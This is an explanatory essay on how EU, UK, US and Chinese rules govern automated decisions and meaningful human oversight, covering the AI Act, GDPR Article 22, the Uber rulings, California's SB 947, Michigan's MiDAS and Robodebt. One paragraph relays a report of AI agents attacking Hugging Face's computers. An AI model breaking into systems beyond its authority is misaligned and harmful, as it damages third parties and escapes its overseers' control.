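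If the reason for requiring human approval is respect for the person affected, a lower error rate does not settle the matter. But respect does not require human approval in every case, since someone who is content with an automatic loan offer loses nothing when no one reads her application. A right to reach a person with authority to change the result, which the GDPR gives in some cases, comes closer to what respect requires. Of the five premises, this one gives the weakest support to compulsory human approval and the strongest to a right to be heard.

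### What the EU's high-risk rules examine

The premises support a check on grave or irreversible actions, but none of them is a reason to regulate only those actions. The AI Act is the largest piece of evidence against commentators' occasional claim that regulators look at the action and not at the output.

The Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. A system is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and public benefits, and border control. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes design and monitoring duties that cover such a system's whole lifecycle, including requirements on accuracy, testing, data quality and human oversight. A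 provider must meet these requirements before it puts the system on the market, so it can break the law before the system has been used in any decision.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve each result. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change the purpose of the system. A recruitment tool that ranks applicants is high-risk whether or not a recruiter confirms its ranking. Human oversight is itself one of the duties that follow from high-risk status (Article 14 of the Act), so adding it does not exempt a company from the others.

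A person's role can still matter indirectly. The Act exempts systems on the Annex III list that perform one of four limited kinds of task, and what people do before or after the system's work may help to show that its task is limited. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| Exempt task | Example inside the exemption | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the material for the person who decides |
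| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Proposing a new assessment based on past decisions |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply | Recommending an outcome in the particular case |

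The provider decides whether an exemption applies, under the authorities' supervision, and must document its reasons and register the system. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate traits such as their reliability or performance at work. This rules out much of the software that people would most like to exempt. A company also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions. If one agent collected CVs, another extracted qualifications and a third ranked the candidates, the whole arrangement would count as high-risk.

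Under Article 22, a credit score's status depends on how lenders use it. According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the draft guidelines on the Act, that use is not relevant there. A system intended to score individuals' creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list even if it produces a label or a ranking instead of a number. The agency can therefore work out whether the Act's duties apply before it sells any scores, but those duties also cover scores that lenders hardly use.

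The Act does take the final action into account. Its list of high-risk uses consists largely of consequential decisions and the assessments that lead to them. When the Commission applies the exemption for preparatory tasks, it considers how close the task is to "the final human decision". The Act uses the final action to identify which systems are high-risk, then regulates how companies build and run them.

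These guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission had missed a 2 February deadline. Legal 500 wrote on 20 November that the consultation had closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final text. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

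The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing by its research service, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. According to Legal 500, the new dates are fixed regardless of when the remaining standards arrive.

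### Rules on models and on content

Some rules are not tied to any particular decision and apply to providers of AI models whatever their customers do with the models. The Parliament's researchers summarise the AI Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, which covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Since August 2025 these providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them.

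Recent incidents show why a law might start with the developer. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their safety practices in response. The newsletter also mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, there may be no official at the last step for a rule to address, and the developer is the obvious party to question.

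US states have also passed laws on the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, was written to make large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer can breach duties like these even if no customer has used the model to make a decision.

Other rules apply directly to what a system generates. The EU's ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, a provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards, such as output filters or training that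 makes the model refuse. The capability to produce the material is not enough on its own. Regulators therefore have to examine the system's design and its likely outputs, whether or not anyone has published an image.

Users break the same ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material, not if they generate it by accident. A provider, by contrast, can prevent thousands of images with one filter. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). So the Commission is also acting against distribution, which comes after the output.

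The AI Act's transparency rules attach one duty to the AI's output and another to the final action. Providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that machines can detect, whatever the user intends to do with the content. But a provider need not tell customers that they are dealing with AI if the AI merely assists a human representative who delivers the final response, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026). If one customer received an AI-written answer from a chatbot and another received the same answer from an employee who pasted it into an email, only the first would be entitled to know where it came from.

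China regulated the content itself early on. Its interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, made companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the generated content and prohibited, for example, incitement to subvert state power. These measures still cover the final action. When a public chatbot answers a question, no editor reviews the text before the reader sees it, so producing the text and releasing it are the same event. The measures apply to the output partly because there is no later step to regulate.

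### Why the rules look in different places

| Kind of rule | What regulators examine | Who has the main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions about people | Whether a machine alone settled a significant outcome | The organisation that decides, or one whose score settles the decision |
| High-risk systems | The intended use, then the system's data, accuracy, testing and oversight | The provider, with some duties for the deployer |
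| General-purpose models | Documentation and, for the most powerful, how the developer manages large-scale risks | The developer |
| Banned or controlled content | What the system foreseeably generates and which safeguards it has | The provider, and users who seek the content deliberately |

Much of this pattern follows from who can see an error. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy women and 9% of creditworthy men. A loan officer cannot detect this difference from a single file, but the provider can detect it by testing the model on 10,000 past loans. Now suppose an applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital. The provider's test cannot reveal this, but an officer who reads her letter can take it into account. Rules on data and testing help providers find errors that recur across many cases, while a person near the final action is better placed to find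 errors specific to one case.

It also matters who can correct an error. A bank can overrule a credit score but usually cannot retrain the model that produced it. The developer can retrain the model but has no say over individual loans. If rules covered only the bank, it would keep finding the same flaw. If they covered only the developer, an applicant wrongly refused a loan would have nobody to ask for a review.

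Deployers will have some duties of their own before any decision. From 2 December 2027, certain users of Annex III systems must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A benefits office that had to complete one might ask, before it sent any refusals, how many files an officer can read in a day.

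Until that date, an applicant in the EU rejected by hiring software can rely on Article 22, but not on the AI Act's rules about how providers build and test such software. The gap will last longer for some applicants. Legal 500 reports that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market at that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a ranking tool in 2026 and never changes it could therefore use it for years without those rules applying. Its applicants' protection would then depend much more on what happens at the final step.

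## What makes a person's control real

A person at the final step protects a rejected applicant only if that person can change the result and seriously considers doing so. Meaningful human involvement therefore requires the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it, the information and time to do so, and the actual use of discretion. If any of these is missing, the reviewer may simply approve the machine's decision.

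The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions gives an example of meaningful human review. An employer's clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Small changes to the manager's situation would make the review a formality.

### Five parts of one review

| Part | Real control | Near miss |
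|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can drop the warning herself | She can object, but the letter goes out at six unless her director steps in |
| Competence | She knows that the clock ignores swapped shifts | She has worked in HR for twenty years, but nobody has told her how the clock treats swaps |
| Information | She sees the recorded times, the rota and the employee's explanation | She sees "late 6 times, warning recommended" |
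| Time | She has four cases to look at this week | She receives sixty cases at three on Friday, and the letters go out at five |
| Use of discretion | She reads the explanation and decides whether it excuses the lateness | She signs every letter and reads the file only if the employee complains |

A job description may give a person authority that the software doesn't enforce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes reviews where a rejection is recorded but the AI programming agent can still carry out the rejected action. In an effective review, a rejection changes what the system can do next. An employer could check its own system by rejecting a test letter and seeing whether it still goes out.

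Authority also weakens if using it takes extra work. If the HR manager can send a warning with one click but has to write two pages to drop one, she will probably drop fewer than she should. The ICO lists the ability to influence the outcome separately from the discretion and authority to alter it. For example, a manager can influence a decision because her director usually follows her advice, even though the authority to change it belongs to the director.

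The ICO expects reviewers to have enough training to understand "the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". For the clock, that training may take ten minutes. Profiling is much harder to understand, and the ICO accepts that its complexity can make it difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome fully. A loan officer cannot trace how a model weighed thousands of past loans, but she can learn which facts the model never receives, such as an applicant's letter about a stay in hospital, and look for those.

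Regulators describe the information a reviewer needs in slightly different ways. The ICO says that a reviewer should take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines say that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes *other* factors into account in the final decision. Zwenneblog (2022), a blog hosted by Leiden University, quotes this passage in Dutch. With only the clock's data, the HR manager may notice that it counted five late arrivals as six, but she needs other information to discover that a strike had stopped the buses.

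The ICO's five criteria do not specify how long a review should take. The guidance does require the review to happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change the result, but a four-second review can meet that condition. A short review can still fail the test if it leaves too little time to consider the relevant data. The benefits officer with 90 seconds a file cannot do so if the file has 40 pages. An inspector could establish this from her working hours and the number of files, without asking her how careful she was.

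Discretion is the hardest part to observe, because a manager who confirms every warning may have read every file or none. She can exercise discretion without changing the result, for example by considering the employee's explanation and deciding that it doesn't excuse the lateness. The ICO's criteria apply to each decision, so careful work on Monday doesn't make up for confirming sixty cases unread on Friday.

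### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The data protection tests apply to a particular decision about a particular person, while Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the system. *Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

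Article 14(4) then lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be in a position to do. Here is what each might mean for software that ranks job applicants:

| Point | What the person must be able to do | What the provider might supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Test results showing that it misreads CVs in two columns, and a chart that would reveal a sudden change in rejections |
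| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Training that includes confident but wrong rankings |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 is a position among applicants and not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to move an applicant from "reject" to "interview" |
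| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that holds unsent rejections and lists those already sent |

Point (b) requires the least, because a recruiter can know that people trust rankings too much and still trust this one too much. The other points concern knowledge or powers that an inspector can check. For point (e), the inspector could press the stop button during a test run and see whether the system leaves half the applicants with no recorded result.

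Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not generally require a human in the loop who approves each result. The provider could comply with a human on the loop, such as a recruiter who monitors software that ranks and rejects applicants all day and who can override or stop it, if that arrangement is proportionate to the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

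AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, takes a similar view in a non-binding guide. It says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and suggests that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its verification and governance should be. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a device failure produces a wrong blood reading, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor checking it. AESIA concludes that control would have passed completely to a system that makes errors.

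Having a doctor approve every dose would prevent this, but a pump that waited for a doctor several times a day would not be very useful. The doctor could instead set a maximum dose in advance, and the pump could stop and alert someone when a reading jumps. This would fit points (a) and (e), but it would catch only wildly wrong readings and miss plausible errors, so the provider would also have to make the sensor reliable. Article 14 allows for this combination, since oversight is meant to deal in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

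The provider can build a stop button, but it cannot ensure that someone with the authority to press it is on duty. The deployer chooses the overseers, sets their hours and decides whether their manager will support them when they override the system. If a benefits office buys a well-designed system but sets its officers an impossible quota, the officers have no real control, even though the provider may have met all five points. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* (2026) argues, in relation to employers, that oversight under the Act must be "substantive rather than merely procedural", with a responsible person who can critically assess the output and depart from it.

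### Where one review passes and another test fails it

Because these rules have different purposes, the same arrangement can satisfy one and fail another. If the recruiter watches the software reject applicants and could stop it at any time, the provider may have satisfied Article 14. But the rejections are still solely automated decisions under both the European guidelines and the ICO's draft, because nobody considered the individual applications. The employer would need an exception in the EU and would have to provide the safeguards in the UK.

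Conversely, a loan officer might reopen every file, phone the applicant and ignore the credit score whenever it looks wrong. Under the passage in the European guidelines, the bank's decision is not solely automated. But the software company has failed points (a) and (c) of Article 14 if it never explained what the score means or where the score goes wrong. Under the ICO's draft, the officer's lack of training might also count against the bank, which seems harsh when he hardly used the score.

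The HR manager's review shows a smaller difference. In the ICO's example, she reviews data from the employer's automated system, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. It is less clear that her review fits the European passage, because the example mentions no other factor that she considered. But the passage describes one situation that is sufficient for human involvement, without presenting it as the only one. A European regulator could reasonably accept her review too, particularly if recorded times are enough to establish lateness.

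The tests can also give different results depending on when a person steps in. If software blocks a driver's account and a person reviews the case a week later because the driver complained, the review may count as a safeguard but not as human involvement in the decision to block the account.

The ICO's criteria could still change because they come from a consultation draft, published on 31 March 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the regulator will withdraw its previous guidance once the new version is final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to finalise it in summer 2026. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq did not expect the code to take effect until 2027, and in November Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026)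 still described it as forthcoming. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so its wording on human involvement will carry more weight than the draft's.

### Uber's risk team in Krakow

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's claim that people had reviewed its decisions to remove drivers. The drivers had asked Uber for their personal data and an explanation of the automated decisions behind their removal. Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, notes that academics disagree about whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only the solely automated decisions in Article 22 (2023). If it does, a company would not have to explain a decision that a person had genuinely reviewed, which gives it a reason to claim that such a review took place.

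Uber said that at least one member of its risk team in Krakow had investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible fraud. According to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court could cite neither an example nor a number of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the removal permanent.

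Uber ran the team in Krakow and could have produced the evidence, so its failure to show what the employees had contributed was enough for the court. The court did not need proof that they had ignored the files. A company that relies on human review therefore has to prepare this evidence before a dispute begins, because an employee is unlikely to remember one of several thousand cases two years later.

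Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that Uber had wrongly rejected three plaintiffs' requests, but that a fourth plaintiff had not sufficiently shown the same. The ruling gave drivers access to the data behind their removal so they could check its accuracy. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, a court in Amsterdam later found that Uber had not complied with an order to explain the removal of two drivers, and made it pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

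The court also ruled that day on drivers' requests to Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. One legal question was whether these requests concerned decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects on the drivers. Human review is harder to apply to allocating journeys than to removing a driver, because a platform can hardly ask someone to approve each journey before a driver receives it.

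The Dutch data protection authority examined Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000, the largest GDPR penalty after Meta's €1.2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The authority found that software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, so the fine is not final.

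The regulators' list of decisions does not include permanent removal for fraud, and the Krakow team worked on suspected fraud, so the two findings describe different failures. In the court case, Uber said that people were involved but could not show that they made a difference. The regulator found that nobody was involved. In both situations, a driver who lost his income could not reach anyone who had considered his case.

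### Why an organisation's own description is weak evidence

Surveys suggest that human checking is common. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites government research on organisations that use AI. Of these, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The figures include many uses of AI that make no decisions about people. They are also self-reported, so Uber could have reported significant checking because of its team in Krakow.

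The same assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because many systems retain some human involvement. Another ICO report, published on the same day as the draft guidance, gives reason to doubt this inference. It covers recruitment and draws on voluntary contact with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were making the decisions.

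Thirty employers who volunteered are too few to estimate how often this happens in Britain, but they show that an employer can sincerely describe a tool as advice when nobody is free to disagree with it. To find out whether people are free to disagree, an inspector has to see what happened in particular cases.

### What a record would have to show

The ICO's draft tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved in a decision, but does not specify what it should contain. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a user's post on a European Commission discussion site, proposes a demanding version. Phiri asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode a confident AI recommendation, what the clinician saw, the confidence score, the model version, the other information available, and whether intervention was still possible.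 The post is not official guidance, and Phiri promotes her own record-keeping framework, but the list is a useful starting point.

Royce Priem, another participant, points out that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision. If nobody recorded what the screen showed or whether the action was still reversible, the hospital cannot reconstruct those facts from later documents. For Uber, the useful facts would have included whether the account was only temporarily blocked when the employee opened the case, and what evidence of fraud the employee could see.

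Mototsugu Shiraki suggests also recording the question the person faced, what they were trying to protect, the limits of their authority and the reasons for their judgment. The reviewer has to write down the reasons when making the decision, because reasons written after a complaint can be adjusted to fit the outcome. One contributor, Remy Wehrung, expects AI tools to collect most of this evidence, since manual record-keeping would not scale. Shiraki replies that software can verify that a review step took place but cannot supply reasons that nobody recorded.

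Phiri's example concerns an override, which is easier to document than an approval because a successful override shows that the person could change the result and did. An approval needs more evidence, since a careful approval and a careless click produce the same letter. For a driver's removal, a convincing record might show that the employee opened the location data, asked the driver about two suspicious trips, found that his explanation contradicted the map, and wrote this down before confirming the removal.

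Selected examples would not be enough, since a company with 5,000 removals can surely find ten careful ones. The company would also need to report how many drivers the team contacted, how many removals it cancelled, and how much time it spent per case. It is easier to expose a false review with these numbers than to prove a real one. If an employee confirmed 400 removals four seconds apart, nobody considered the drivers' explanations, but ten-minute gaps could mean either that the employee was reading or that the file was open while they were away.

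Writing down reasons also takes time away from reviewing. An officer who has 90 seconds for a file and spends 40 of them typing a reason will either read less or paste "reviewed and agreed" into every case. An organisation that requires written reasons therefore also has to give its officers fewer files, or the records will mainly show that they had too little time.

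## Approvals that decide a person's job, credit, benefits or care

Uber's drivers had to go to court to find out whether a person had considered their removal. Some laws try to settle that question in advance by naming acts that software may not carry out by itself, such as dismissing an employee or denying an operation. Credit in the EU falls under the general restriction on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, which since the SCHUFA ruling can cover the credit score as well as the bank's refusal. The laws on jobs, platform accounts, medical care and face recognition are narrower and differ a good deal in what they expect the person to do.

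### Dismissing employees in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on the system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and it may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Neither rule applies if the employer gives the output less weight.

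National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag against her.

However, the law does not require the reviewer to open that file. He may corroborate the decision with either the data behind the output or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If he looks only at the timecards, he will confirm that she was absent. In June the bill still required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the final wording, he can rely on a check that would catch counting errors but miss anything the timecards leave out.

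The employee learns about the system when she is told she has lost her job. The employer must then tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of her own data that the system used, but the law gives her no chance to answer the accusation before she loses her job.

If someone shows a court or the labor commissioner that an employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because only the employer has the files. But the employee cannot bring the case herself under this law. The labor commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor must do it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.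 The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at the state's minimum wage, although a court can also award other remedies.

### What the 2025 veto changed

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). It would also have required employers to give notice before using most systems.

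In the veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools. He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because employers could use ratings to reward good work. According to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, the state's privacy agency was about to introduce partly overlapping rules, and Newsom also wanted to see how well those worked first.

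Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, removed the advance notice and the ban on customer ratings. Business groups still opposed SB 947 in June, saying that it would be costly, that any misstep could lead to litigation, and that it might discourage tools that reduce bias in decisions. The legislature narrowed the bill again before passing it, partly by limiting it to employees.

That last change excluded some of the workers whose stories had supported the earlier bill. In a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 7, EFF (2025), a digital rights group, described Amazon Flex delivery drivers who reported losing their work because of traffic jams, road works or locked apartment complexes. It also described nurses who found shifts through apps and lost access after missing work because of illness or a car breakdown. Companies often treat such workers as independent contractors, and SB 947 does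 not help them unless they can establish that they are employees.

### Closing an account on a platform

The European Union's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through an app whether or not they are employees. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account or contract, or any decision "of equivalent detriment", must "be taken by a human being". This rule applies even if the platform did not rely much on its software.

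The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. It protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing this work, which SB 947 does not do for its reviewers.

By the day a decision to close a worker's account takes effect, the platform must give him written reasons. He can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate him.

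Read literally, Article 10(5) covers temporary blocks, so software that suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, as Uber's did, would break it. If a passenger reported at three in the morning that her driver was drunk, the platform would need someone on duty to suspend him. A large company can afford a night shift, but it would be a much heavier burden for a small one. A platform probably couldn't avoid the rule by leaving the driver's account open and offering him no jobs, because that would do him equivalent harm.

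The directive protects pay less strongly. If the platform refuses to pay for a job, the worker has a right to reasons and a review, but the directive does not clearly require a person to make that decision. A courier who earns 50 cents less per job than his colleagues can find out the system's main parameters, but nobody has to approve each fee.

EU governments had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and most did not. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft as of late November. The European Commission can take late governments to the CJEU, which can fine them. Until Germany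 implements the directive, a driver there generally cannot enforce it against a private platform and has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Whose approval counts

Laws on medical care often require a professional qualification, unlike SB 947 and the directive. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI when they review requests for treatment, but only a physician or another competent licensed health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A newer Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

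A licence shows that the reviewer was able to judge the case, but she may not have done so. A cardiologist may be no better than a clerk at judging a request for spinal surgery, and a doctor with 300 requests a day has too little time for each one, as does a benefits officer with 300 files.

Remote biometric identification systems can, for example, match faces in a crowd against a database. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's online guide, bars deployers from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

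The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer errors when it depends on the first. Suppose each of two guards at a stadium accepts one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept one in a hundred. If the second guard sees that the first has clicked "confirmed" and does the same, the rate stays at one in ten and the second guard adds no protection. Even guards who cannot see each other's answers may make the same mistake when the photograph is blurred.

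The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rest of Article 14 still applies when the exemption is used, but it does not necessarily require even one person to confirm each match.

### Michigan's fraud findings

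Michigan's unemployment system is an unusually detailed example of what can happen when no person has to approve a decision. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system that looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the process, based on lawyers' accounts and court documents. When the system flagged a claimant, it sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that she might have had no reason to check. She had ten days to answer, and then received a letter accusing her of fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from her wages and tax refunds.

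Northern Express reported the case of a claimant with a part-time job who was paid every two weeks and divided each paycheck by two to report her weekly earnings. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures didn't match, and the system classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned what she had supposedly done only near the end.

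The agency established over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, so a $1,000 discrepancy could lead to a demand for over $5,000.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed old cases. Some had gone through the computer alone, while staff had taken some part in others:

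| Cases reviewed | Who made the finding | Share reversed or found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 22,000, results published in 2016 | Computer alone | 93% |
| 40,195, in the agency's fuller review | Computer alone | 85% |
| About half of a batch of 28,000, by May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | About 44% |

The 93% comes from a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the 85% from the State of Michigan, and the 44%, an interim figure, from the Associated Press (2017). The agency's fuller review left out cases that claimants had already appealed. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency asked whether the claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether they had tried to commit fraud, so some people may have made an honest mistake and still owed the money.

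The figures cannot establish that staff involvement halved the errors, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. Suppose the computer flags 100 claimants, of whom 85 are innocent. If it accuses all of them, 85% of the findings are wrong. If investigators clear 73 of the innocent claimants and accuse the other 27 people, 12 of those findings are wrong, or 44%. But now suppose the computer referred only its stronger cases, in which 44 out of 100 claimants were innocent, and the investigators confirmed every accusation. Their findings would also be wrong 44% of the time, although they had prevented no errors.

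To tell these apart, we would need to know how many flagged claimants the staff had cleared and why the computer had referred them. It would also help to know what the staff did, since "some staff involvement" could mean either a phone call to the employer or a glance at the screen.

Poor data is another possible explanation. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press report carried by Government Technology, describes agency records that point to a major fault in importing data. The system often accused people without all the information it needed. If the import fault was the cause, repairing it might have prevented many false accusations without any human review, and a reviewer with the same incomplete record might have reached the same conclusion as the system.

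The figures show that automatic findings were unfit for use, even if the true error rate was well below 85%. They also show that some human involvement did not make the findings reliable, since about 44% of those reviewed were still overturned. Michigan then passed a law barring the agency from finding fraud without human verification. The agency also reformed other procedures in those years, so a later drop in false accusations would not show how much the human check had helped.

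For many claimants, the correction came too late to repair the damage. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court limited a class action to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The University of Michigan (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Some 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement approved by a court in January 2024.

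### Robodebt's faulty rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, reduced how much staff checked income differences before the welfare agency demanded money. The agency compared the tax office's yearly income figure for each person with the income the person had reported every fortnight. If the two seemed to differ and the person could not supply old payslips, the system could spread the yearly figure evenly over the 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from it.

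Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income. Averaged over the year, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income in every fortnight when she correctly reported none. The Michigan claimant also assumed even pay when she halved her two-week wage, and the state treated this as evidence of fraud. The Australian government made the same assumption itself and billed people on the basis of it.

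In a November 2019 court case, the government accepted that it could not lawfully base a debt on such averages alone. It later refunded or cancelled the debts of hundreds of thousands of people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

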